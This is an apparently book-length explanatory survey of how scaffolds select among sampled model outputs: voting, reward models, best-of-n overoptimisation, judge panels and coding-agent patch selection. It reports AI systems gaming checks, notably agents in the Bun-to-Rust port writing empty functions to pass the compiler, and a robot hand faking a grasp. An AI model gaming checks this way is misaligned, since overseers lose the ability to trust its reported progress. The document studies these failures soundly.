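With p = 0.7 and 14 votes, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. The total number of votes doesn't appear in the formula, so a two-vote lead gives the same confidence after two votes as after fourteen. A scaffold could therefore save computation by stopping once the lead is large enough. At p = 0.7, a four-vote lead gives about 97% confidence.

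The calculation assumes that p is known and the same for every vote. On a hard question, p may be below one half, and a growing lead is then more likely to belong to the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winner correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, so low agreement can flag answers that need a closer look. High agreement is a less reliable sign that an answer is right. In the fact-checking example, the winning verdict would get about 27 of 40 votes on the easy claim and 22 on the hard one, where it's wrong. It would be hard to choose a threshold in advance that reliably separated the two.

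A vote can also give more weight to samples in which the model is more confident. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability that PaLM-540B assigned to the whole solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. The model had assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, so the weights barely changed the count.

### Outputs that are hard to count

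Voting only works when correct answers can match. Correct solutions to Henry's problem all end in 25, but two good essays, two software patches that fix the same bug, or two workable travel plans will almost never be identical. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) list this among the known limits of voting and add that voting uses samples inefficiently when a question has many possible answers.

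One substitute is to change the task so that outputs can match. The fact-checking experiment did this by offering four fixed verdicts instead of asking for a written assessment. A scaffold can compare programs by their behaviour instead of their text, as AlphaCode did. This works less well for a patch to a large piece of software, because someone must first decide which behaviour to compare.

Wang and colleagues suggested another approach for open-ended text, measuring whether two outputs agree or contradict each other. Translation researchers had already used a similar method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the output most similar on average to all the others. Someone still has to choose the measure of similarity, and that choice sets the criterion for selection. The method suits translation, where most good versions of a sentence have nearly the same meaning. Applied to the Guardian's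 eight GPT-3 drafts, it would have picked the most typical one, which isn't what Fontanella-Khan was looking for.

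## What does a learned scorer add, and when does it mislead?

A learned scorer is a model trained on labelled outputs to give any new output a number. If the number is a proxy for correctness or human preference, researchers call the scorer a *reward model*. Unlike a majority vote, the scorer rates each sample separately, so it can pick an answer that appeared once in a hundred samples or choose among essays that never match. In *best-of-n* selection, the scaffold draws n samples, scores them all and submits the highest-scoring one.

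### Learning to mark school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built a learned scorer for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems introduced in the same paper. They trained a GPT-3 model on written solutions to about 7,500 problems. The model then generated 100 solutions to each problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the answer key. A second model learned from these marks to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For each new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and submitted the one with the highest estimate.

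People wrote the problems and the answer key, but nobody had to read the roughly 750,000 solutions used to train the scorer. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a scorer of the same size did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. Selection therefore helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. With small training sets the scorer didn't help, probably because it memorised the right answers instead of learning to recognise good reasoning.

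Even with plenty of data, the scorer may not have checked the reasoning closely. A large generator paired with a small scorer did much better than a small generator paired with a large scorer. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a hint that scorers often relied on rough cues to tell good solutions from bad ones.

Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 per problem, then began to fall. The team suggested that a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the scorer wrongly rated highly. Letting several of the highest-scoring solutions vote on the final answer partly remedied this, because a wrong solution with an unusually high score then wins only if other high-scoring solutions share its answer. The best number of voting solutions was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

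### Scoring the result or each step

A label based on the final answer marks a solution correct even if faulty reasoning led to the right answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared such labels with labels for each step. They paid people to read solutions to problems from MATH, the harder collection on which voting levelled off, and to mark each step up to the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A scorer trained on these step labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution.

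The step scorer chose a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both majority voting and a scorer trained on final answers, and its lead grew as the number of samples increased towards the maximum of 1,860 per problem. Lightman and colleagues also tested all three selectors on recent exams that the models couldn't have seen in training, using 100 samples per question:

| Exam | Questions | Final-answer scorer | Step scorer | Majority vote |
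|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The final-answer scorer did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams, which American students take for college credit. Its small overall lead came entirely from the AMC, a mathematics competition. One likely reason is that wrong answers to the AP questions differed from one another, so the most common answer was usually right.

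The two scorers were trained on different sets of solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. To isolate it, the team used the large step scorer in place of human labellers and trained small scorers on identical solutions. Those trained on step labels again did better at every training set size. An earlier study of grade-school problems had found little difference between the two kinds of label, but it used far fewer step labels.

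A scorer that multiplies the estimates for each step tends to favour short solutions, even when the steps in a longer one are just as likely to be correct. If every step has a 98% chance of being correct, a five-step solution scores 90% and a twenty-step solution scores 67%.

Step labels take much more human work than final-answer labels. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) reports that several later projects generated step labels automatically, using Monte Carlo estimation. In the usual form of this method, a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often those completions reach the right answer. This measures whether the model can still succeed from that point, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. A wrong step may still get a good label if a strong model notices the error and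 recovers from it.

### Bare scores and written judgements

The scorers described so far give a number and no explanation. A judging model is a language model that reads a candidate and gives a verdict in words, often after writing out its reasons. It can rework the problem before deciding. Its instructions can state the criterion in ordinary language, so it doesn't need labelled examples for each new task. A person can also read its reasons, although those reasons may not have determined the verdict.

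A judging model that writes out its reasons uses more computation than a step scorer, which can mark a whole solution in a single pass. When calculating how to divide a budget between generating and checking, Iyengar counted each call to a judging model as equal to generating another candidate. On that assumption, calling the judge ten times per candidate would leave room in the budget for about a tenth as many candidates. The judge's verdict can also change from one call to the next because its output is partly random.

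### How far best-of-n moves the output

Best-of-n changes which outputs people receive without changing the model. Researchers measure this change as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each output, then average these logarithms over the outputs the selector submits.

To calculate it for best-of-n, rank everything the model could produce by score, and let u be an output's position on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An output at position u wins only if the other n − 1 samples all rank below it, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n samples could be the winner, so selection multiplies the output's probability by n·u^(n−1). With n = 8, the very best output becomes eight times more likely and one in the middle becomes sixteen times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor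 over the winners gives

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. At n = 1,000 the formula gives about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. The simple count of alternatives, log2(n), gives about 10 bits. That figure would be right only if every winner became n times more likely, but only the very best output does.

Many papers quoted this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a scorer prefers 1. Selection can at most double the probability of a 1, however many samples the scaffold draws, so the divergence never exceeds one bit, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the model has so many possible outputs that samples rarely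 repeat, as with long essays.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that the highest-scoring of n samples scores higher than a fresh sample with a probability of at most n/(n + 1), which is 99.9% for a thousand samples. But the scorer's ranking need not match true quality.

### Where true quality peaks

Reliably measuring whether higher scores mean better outputs takes a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a second reward model, a 6-billion-parameter "gold" model whose scores counted as the truth. The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. They then selected outputs by proxy score and checked their gold scores.

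As n increased, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. This is *overoptimisation*. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the gains erode. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

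| Samples | Divergence in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples. The decline after the peak is slow because each further nat of divergence requires nearly three times as many samples. In this example the gain would return to zero only at about 24 million samples.

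The researchers chose the form of the curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a run of up to 60,000 samples well. This is better evidence for the curve than if they had fitted it afterwards. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

Random scoring errors alone don't explain why true quality peaks and then falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An output that scores four points above the mean is then, on average, two points better than the mean, and the other two points are error. The highest-scoring output is therefore worse, on average, than its score suggests, but a higher score still means a better output on average. For true quality to fall, the errors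 must follow a different pattern among the highest scores.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps, and hard selection favors those overlong answers.

### A small example of the peak

Suppose a scorer gives each solution 1, 2 or 3 points, and that 1,000 typical samples fall into these groups:

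| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 496 | 17% |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 20% |

The scorer is quite good at separating the first two groups. The third consists of a few odd solutions that it badly overrates. The scaffold submits the highest-scoring sample and breaks ties at random:

| Samples | Chance that at least one scores 3 | Chance that the submitted one is correct |
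|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 72.0% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 53.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 20.4% |

A pool of ten usually contains a sample scored 2 but none scored 3, so the scaffold submits a solution from the good group. A pool of a thousand almost always contains a sample scored 3, which is usually wrong. The scaffold then does worse than picking at random, although about 400 of the thousand samples are correct. Iyengar gives the general formula, in which the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest possible score as the number of samples grows, however accurate the scorer is at lower scores.

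An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the problem, because the third group contains only five samples in a thousand. Catching it would require testing accuracy on the samples that the scorer ranks first in large pools, which are the ones the scaffold submits.

### Limits and remedies

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved theorems that formalize this intuition. They measured a scorer's quality by its average squared error over the base model's ordinary outputs. This average can be small even if the error is large on rare outputs. For example, an error of 1 on one output in a hundred, and none elsewhere, gives an average squared error of 0.01.

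How much damage this can do depends on how far the best available policy (a rule for choosing outputs) departs from the base model. Huang and colleagues used a coefficient C, the average factor by which that policy makes its outputs more likely. They proved that for any selection method there is some case in which it falls short of the best policy by at least

¼ × √(C × average squared error)

With C = 100 and an average squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25, compared with a typical scorer error of 0.1. More computation can't remove this limit because it comes from the scorer's errors. A base model that already produces good answers fairly often has a smaller C, so it can work with a less accurate scorer.

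With the right n, best-of-n can do as well as the theory allows, provided the best policy makes no output vastly more likely than the base model does. If that condition holds only on average, which is more realistic, best-of-n can fall short of the optimum, and it gets worse once n passes a critical size. A proposed alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, favours high-scoring candidates but penalises making any output much more likely than the base model does, so an extreme score alone doesn't guarantee that a candidate is chosen.

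In an experiment on GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the new method's accuracy levelled off. Users of the method must still choose the strength of the penalty by judging how far to trust the scorer. The method keeps extra samples from lowering accuracy, but it doesn't improve a poor scorer.

More labels also help, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the proxy-and-gold experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded each one's best result with up to 8,192 samples. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

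A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The larger training sets also covered more prompts, from two to a thousand, and that variety may explain some of the benefit. According to the paper's theory, the divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so someone with few labels should draw few samples.

Another approach is to combine several scorers, in the hope that an output that fools one won't fool the rest. This fails when the scorers make the same mistakes. Such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and others, which Aouad and colleagues cite.

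Choosing which solutions to label can also help. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed their labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current scorer, since these were the errors best-of-n would have submitted. In simulations, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as random selection did.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Weaver, a system that Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines many weak verifiers into a single score. Its public data include verdicts from eight judging models and scores from 19 reward models. Iyengar used the data to compare selectors on MATH-500 (the test problems from the step-scoring study) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generated all the candidate answers.

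A combined score can be much better than one judge on one kind of question and worse on another. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% of the time with four samples and 93% with 64, while a random pick from the answers that the judges accepted was right about 81% of the time. On GPQA, the Weaver score reached only about 43%, while a single judge's verdict on each candidate gave 46% to 49%.

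The judges also tended to accept the same wrong answers. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted about 51% of the wrong answers. If every judge had accepted wrong answers at that rate, independently of the others, only about 15% would have been accepted by six or more.

This matters when a scaffold asks for several verdicts on each candidate and follows the majority, which can reinforce shared mistakes just as a vote on answers can. Iyengar worked out exactly when this lowers precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which limits success when the number of samples is very large. Let T₁ be the probability that one verdict accepts a correct answer and F₁ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Let Tₖ and Fₖ be the same probabilities for a majority of k verdicts, with k odd. Asking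 k times instead of once lowers precision exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

In words, precision falls if the majority increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

Suppose that 40% of samples are correct, and that every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the rest. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and have a 75% chance of fooling any one judge, while the others have a 5% chance. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A very large panel voting by majority accepts all the convincing wrong answers and none of the others, which raises the share of wrong answers accepted to 60%. The panel still accepts 90% of correct answers, so precision falls from 56% to 50%.

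An increase in false acceptances doesn't by itself lower precision. If each judge instead has a 60% chance of accepting any given correct answer, a large panel accepts all the correct answers. Precision then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel accepts as many wrong answers as before.

With real judges, the effect of extra verdicts differed between the two sets of questions. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and that of correct answers by 1.026, so precision fell in the pooled data. It also fell on 61% of the individual problems. Success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, so the extra verdicts brought no benefit despite the extra compute. On GPQA, nine verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly increased that of correct ones. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points with four samples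 and 4.8 with 64. Knowing which case applies requires testing the judges on questions with known answers.

### What the labels pass on

A learned scorer reproduces the standard in its labels, including parts that nobody intended. GSM8K's scorer learned from an answer key written by contractors. After earlier corrections, other contractors solved a sample of the problems again and still disagreed on 1.7% of them. People also set the rule that a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, which taught the scorer to approve some faulty reasoning.

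Step labels leave more to individual judgement. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral included steps that were technically valid but unhelpful. The researchers decided later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad. To join the main round of labelling, each person had to match the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test problems. The scorer is therefore trained to reproduce one research team's idea of a good step, as the labellers understood it.

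Human preferences may have no answer key. A preference model usually learns from pairs of outputs, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a labeller would prefer one output to the other. In a common version, an output that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The score therefore predicts what a labeller would choose, which may differ from what the labeller would want after checking carefully.

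Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment couldn't measure this gap, because it treated the gold model's scores as the truth. They cited an earlier case where people trained a simulated robot hand by choosing between clips of its behaviour. The hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Selecting more strongly for what those people chose would have produced a more convincing fake grasp.

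Random mistakes in labels do less harm than mistakes most labellers share. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of their 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain still grew with more data in much the same way, because random errors partly cancel. But if most labellers tend to prefer confident answers, correct or not, the scorer will only learn that preference more precisely from more of their labels.

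## How do coding agents test, revise and select their own work?

A contest program is short and self-contained, but a bug fix has to fit into an existing project with hundreds or thousands of files. The person who reports the bug also rarely supplies a test for it. A *coding agent* is a language model in a scaffold that lets it open files, edit them and run commands, so it can look for the cause of a bug before changing anything. The change it submits is a *patch*, and one complete attempt, from reading the report to submitting a patch, is a *rollout*.

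Much of the research on choosing patches uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. Each problem has some hidden tests that fail on the old code and must pass after the fix, and others that already pass and must keep passing. A patch counts as correct if it passes all of them, though the project's maintainers might still reject it.

### One bug, two designs

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these problems, a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Saving a figure crashed if it contained a small inset plot and the user had asked for tight margins. Matplotlib called a positioning function without a renderer, the object that draws the figure, and later code tried to use one.

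In a *revision loop*, the agent keeps changing a single patch until it seems to work. A rollout on this bug might go as follows:

1. A person reports the crash and gives the report to the agent.
2. The model chooses files to read, and the scaffold returns their contents.
3. The model writes a short script that saves such a figure. The scaffold runs it and it crashes, which confirms that it reproduces the bug.
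4. The model edits the positioning code. The scaffold reruns the script, which now fails with a different error.
5. The scaffold adds the error message to the model's prompt, and the model revises its edit.
6. The script succeeds and the model submits the patch.
7. A person reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the project.

In *parallel selection*, the agent makes several independent attempts and the scaffold keeps one:

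1. A person reports the crash and gives the report to the agent.
2. The scaffold starts ten rollouts, each with its own copy of the code.
3. The model produces a patch in each rollout without seeing the other nine.
4. The scaffold runs the project's existing tests on all ten patches and rejects any patch that breaks something.
5. The scaffold scores the remaining patches, perhaps by running new tests that the model has written or by asking a judging model.
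6. The scaffold submits the patch with the highest score and discards the others.
7. A person reads that patch and decides whether to merge it.

A failed test in a revision loop gives the model information for its next attempt, whereas in parallel selection it only removes a candidate. The loop can therefore reach a patch that the model would almost never write in one attempt. But it can also carry early mistakes forward. If the model misreads the bug and writes a script that checks for the wrong behaviour, later turns only refine a wrong patch. In a fresh rollout the model may interpret the bug better, but this helps only if the scaffold can then identify the better patch. AlphaCode relied entirely on parallel selection. The coding agents below mostly combine the two designs by running a revision loop inside each of several rollouts.

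### What a scaffold can check

The project's existing tests are the easiest to use because people have already written them. They can show that a patch breaks something, but they rarely show that it fixes the bug. A test that detected the bug would have been failing before anyone reported it, so the existing tests usually pass even if the patch changes nothing. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,550 tasks from GitHub. On average, each had 42 tests that already passed and only two failing tests that the fix had to make pass.

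To check the fix itself, a model can write a new test that reproduces the bug. A useful test fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix. It helps choose between candidate patches only if some pass and others fail. If the model has misunderstood the bug report, its test may pass a patch based on the same misunderstanding.

A trained patch scorer usually reads the record of a rollout and is asked whether the patch is correct. The scaffold takes the probabilities the scorer assigns to "yes" and "no" and uses the share for "yes" as the score. The scorer doesn't need a working copy of the software, but a long record contains many irrelevant cues. Raghavendra and colleagues gave their judging models only the final patch, because earlier work had found that an agent's written reasoning could sway the verdict.

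A *rubric* is a checklist for one bug. A judging model marks each item as met or not, and the scaffold adds up the weights of the items that are met. Suppose a rubric has two essential items worth 3 points each, one important item worth 2, and two minor items worth 1 each. A patch that misses only one essential item scores 7 out of 10, and a patch that misses only the two minor items scores 8.

In a tournament, like the one in GenCluster, the judging model compares patches two at a time, which can be easier than scoring each one in isolation. With 16 patches, a knockout takes only 15 comparisons, but a correct patch has to win four in a row. If only one patch is correct and the judge picks it 80% of the time, that patch wins the knockout only 41% of the time. Comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, but the correct patch then wins 12 of its 15 on average, while each of the others wins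 about seven. An occasional wrong verdict therefore does little harm, though a patch with a flaw that the judge consistently favors would still win.

### Both designs in CodeMonkeys

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combined revision and selection in one system. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, so its scores are far below those of newer models. For each problem, the system ran ten independent rollouts. In each, the model first spent up to eight turns writing and debugging a script to reproduce the bug, then up to eight turns editing the code and rerunning the script. It could also revise the script during the second stage, which is useful because a script that fails on the old code may be broken and keep failing after a correct fix.

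At least one of the ten patches was correct on 69.8% of the problems, while a randomly chosen patch was correct on 45.8%. The scaffold ran all ten scripts on all ten patches and kept the three patches that passed the most scripts. A patch will usually pass the script from its own rollout, so the ranking depends mostly on the other nine. A judging model then compared the three remaining patches. It could write new tests to tell them apart, see the results and write more tests before choosing one. The system solved 57.4% of the problems, about halfway between the rates for random and perfect selection.

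When the judging model chose from the three patches that had passed the most scripts, it did better than taking the patch with the most passes. It did worse than that baseline when it read all ten patches and chose one without running anything.

Ehrlich and colleagues also varied the number of turns and rollouts. After the first few of each, spending the same money on more turns or more rollouts gave similar coverage. The final scores could still differ, because extra rollouts leave more patches to choose from, while a single long rollout leaves only one. Raising the limit on turns also made no difference when the model ended a loop early by wrongly approving its own work.

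The same selector was less effective on patches from different systems. The team gave it five patches per problem, one from CodeMonkeys and four from systems near the top of the public rankings. Picking at random solved 60.9% of problems, the selector solved 66.2%, and a perfect choice would have solved 80.8%, so the selector closed only about 27% of the gap between random and perfect choice. This may be because each system had already submitted its best guess, which would leave fewer obviously bad patches to reject.

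R2E-Gym, a 2025 project by Naman Jain and others, used a trained scorer and tests in sequence to choose among candidates. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scorer first rates every candidate and the scaffold keeps the better half. It then runs the existing tests and some model-written ones, and uses the scorer's ratings to choose among the candidates that remain. Sun and colleagues list R2E-Gym's 32-billion-parameter model at 34.4% with one rollout and 49.4% when choosing among 16. Han and colleagues generated new rollouts with the same model and got 46.6% from much the same procedure, so a difference of two or three points between such systems may not mean much.

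### Rubrics against other selectors

Raghavendra and colleagues compared several selectors on the same candidate patches. Two fairly small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, attempted each of the 500 problems 16 times, producing 8,000 patches per model. To create the rubrics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each project's code and wrote a checklist of about 20 items. These covered whether the patch changed the right places, met the request, avoided cheating such as weakening tests, and would run properly. OpenAI's GPT-5 then graded the patches against these checklists without running the code.

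The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Selector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Patch most similar to one written by Claude | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5's estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric written by Claude, marked by GPT-5 | 40.6 | 54.2 |
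| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubrics recovered 63% of the difference between random and perfect selection for Qwen3-32B and 56% for Qwen3-Coder. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, but comparisons between selectors are more precise than that because all of them chose from the same patches.

Picking the patch whose text most resembled the others, a substitute for majority voting, recovered about a third of the difference. Tests written by Claude, a much stronger model, recovered only slightly more. Those tests had to run without errors in an unfamiliar project and separate good patches from bad ones. If Claude failed to produce a usable test file, every patch for that problem scored zero and the selector could not tell them apart. CodeMonkeys, by contrast, could use ten scripts per problem.

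Access to the code let Claude write more specific rubrics. An item could name the class that needed a new method, instead of saying only that the patch should change the right part of the program. When rubrics were written from the bug report alone, the share of problems solved fell by 4.0 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. But a specific rubric may penalize a correct fix for changing a part of the code it didn't expect. Patches written by the projects' own programmers scored 0.82 out of 1 on Claude's rubrics, and often lost points because of where they changed the code.

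Some of the disagreement between the hidden tests and the rubric was useful. On the Matplotlib bug, Qwen3-32B submitted a patch that returned an empty box whenever the renderer was missing. The patch passed every hidden test but scored poorly on the rubric.

Much of the benefit came from using stronger models to judge weaker ones. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the rubrics for its own patches and GPT-5 still graded them, the score fell from 54% to about 45%, only five points above random choice. Anyone who can pay for Claude to study each bug could also have it write the patch. In the similarity test, Claude wrote a patch for every problem, but the scaffold used that patch only to find the most similar Qwen patch. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to judge patches than about how to get the best patch for a given budget.

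### SWE-World and the reference fix

Running a project's tests requires installing the project and everything it depends on, which often fails. SWE-World avoids this by replacing code execution with trained models. An ordinary program still reads and edits files, but when the agent runs code, a model predicts the output, including any error messages. At the end, another model predicts the test results and gives a verdict of pass or fail. To choose among patches, the scaffold collects three verdicts on each one and submits the patch with the highest average.

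Sun and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one rollout and 68.2% when this selector chose among eight rollouts. Two earlier trained scorers reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same task. The final scores came from running the real tests on the chosen patches, so errors in the simulated verdicts could not have inflated the 68.2%.

The comparison is nevertheless unfair. The prompt for SWE-World's selector includes the benchmark's hidden tests and the reference fix, which is the patch the project's programmers wrote, and it instructs the model to compare the agent's patch with that fix. The two rival scorers judged the record of the rollout without the tests or the fix. The model that simulated command output during the rollouts also had the reference fix in its prompt, so even the 55.0% may be somewhat high.

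A new bug has no reference fix yet, so the gain of about 4.5 points from the two other scorers is a better guide to what a trained scorer could add in practice. SWE-World's design makes more sense for training, where the fix is already known and the aim is to avoid setting up thousands of projects. An agent trained on 5,700 rollouts did about as well with simulated output (52.2%) as with real output (51.4%).

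### What selection costs

Running CodeMonkeys on all 500 problems cost $2,292, or about $4.60 per problem. The final selection accounted for $132 of this, or 5.8%. Another $440 went to writing the test scripts, which the system used both to revise patches and to vote on them. Together, the final selection and the test scripts made up about a quarter of the total.

Raghavendra and colleagues put the cost of selecting among 16 patches at 29 cents per problem with rubrics, 52 cents with model-written tests and 74 cents with comparison to a patch written by Claude. Writing the rubric cost almost 25 of the 29 cents and marking each patch cost only about 0.3 cents, so doubling the number of patches would add about five cents.

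Selection uses far more tokens when a scorer reads the full record of every rollout. For DeepSWE-Preview, an open coding agent that selects in the same way as R2E-Gym, Han and colleagues found that generating 16 candidates took about 850,000 tokens per problem and choosing among them took about 1,050,000, because the scorer had to read all 16 rollouts at roughly 53,000 tokens each. Selection may account for a smaller share of the money spent than of the tokens, since providers usually charge less for text that a model reads than for text it writes.

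Han and colleagues replaced that first reading with a filter that uses hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. The filter compares these with hidden states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training rollouts, combines the result with a small learned score, and keeps the higher-scoring half of the candidates. This cut the tokens spent on selection by 62%. The share of problems solved barely changed, going from 59.3% to 60.1%, a difference of four problems.

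### Deciding that the work is finished

An agent in a revision loop also needs a stopping rule. In the research systems above, a rollout ends when the model submits its patch or reaches a limit. The limit was eight turns for each stage of CodeMonkeys, 30 or 50 for the Qwen models in the rubric experiment, and 150 for SWE-World. In the rubric experiment, the scaffold reminded the model every five turns how many were left, then submitted whatever patch existed when they ran out. A patch may therefore have been submitted because the tests passed, because the model wrongly approved its own work, or because it reached the limit.

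Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also lets users set up loops that run until an outside check is satisfied. Anthropic calls these dynamic workflows. For example, a user might have one agent fix each error on a list, and repeat this until a new check finds no errors. The user therefore has to choose a check that the agents can't satisfy without doing the work.

### Porting Bun to Rust

The largest published example of such loops is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun suffered from crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in handling memory, and the Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working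 at once. He has an interest in the result, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model.

The copies of Claude worked on different parts of the program, so the port relied on revision loops, with no selection among rival versions. In a typical loop, one copy made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume it was wrong. Sumner's reason was that a model, like a human programmer, is biased towards approving code it has just written. In one case the reviewers noticed that the new code would free the same memory twice, although it had compiled without errors.

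| Stage | Automatic check | What Sumner did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the translation rules | Reviews by other copies of Claude | Spent three hours discussing the rules, then read them over |
| Translating 1,448 files | Two reviews of each file against the original and the rules | Tried three files first, then banned commands that made the agents overwrite each other's work |
| Getting the code to compile | The Rust compiler, which reported about 16,000 errors | Noticed that agents were replacing faulty functions with empty ones, and changed the reviewers' instructions |
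| Making the program behave as before | Bun's existing tests | Limited the agents' memory and processor use, and checked that the tests were really running |
| Merging and release | The full tests on six platforms | Tried commands by hand, merged the code and held back the release |

The existing tests were close to an ideal check for this port, though such tests reveal little about whether a bug fix works. The new program was meant to behave like the old one, and the tests recorded how the old one behaved. They were written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they could test either version without changes. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. People had built the suite before the port began, and Sumner reports that no test was skipped or deleted during it.

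The compiler was easier to cheat because an empty function still compiles, and for a while some agents wrote empty functions. They also began writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and both habits stopped within a few hours. The rule came only after a person read the agents' output and saw that the error count was falling for the wrong reason.

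When code went wrong, Sumner generally changed the workflow that produced it instead of fixing the code by hand. The port added more than a million lines, too many for one person to read in 11 days. Sumner read much of the new code alongside the original, and also spent time checking that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and enforcing the rules.

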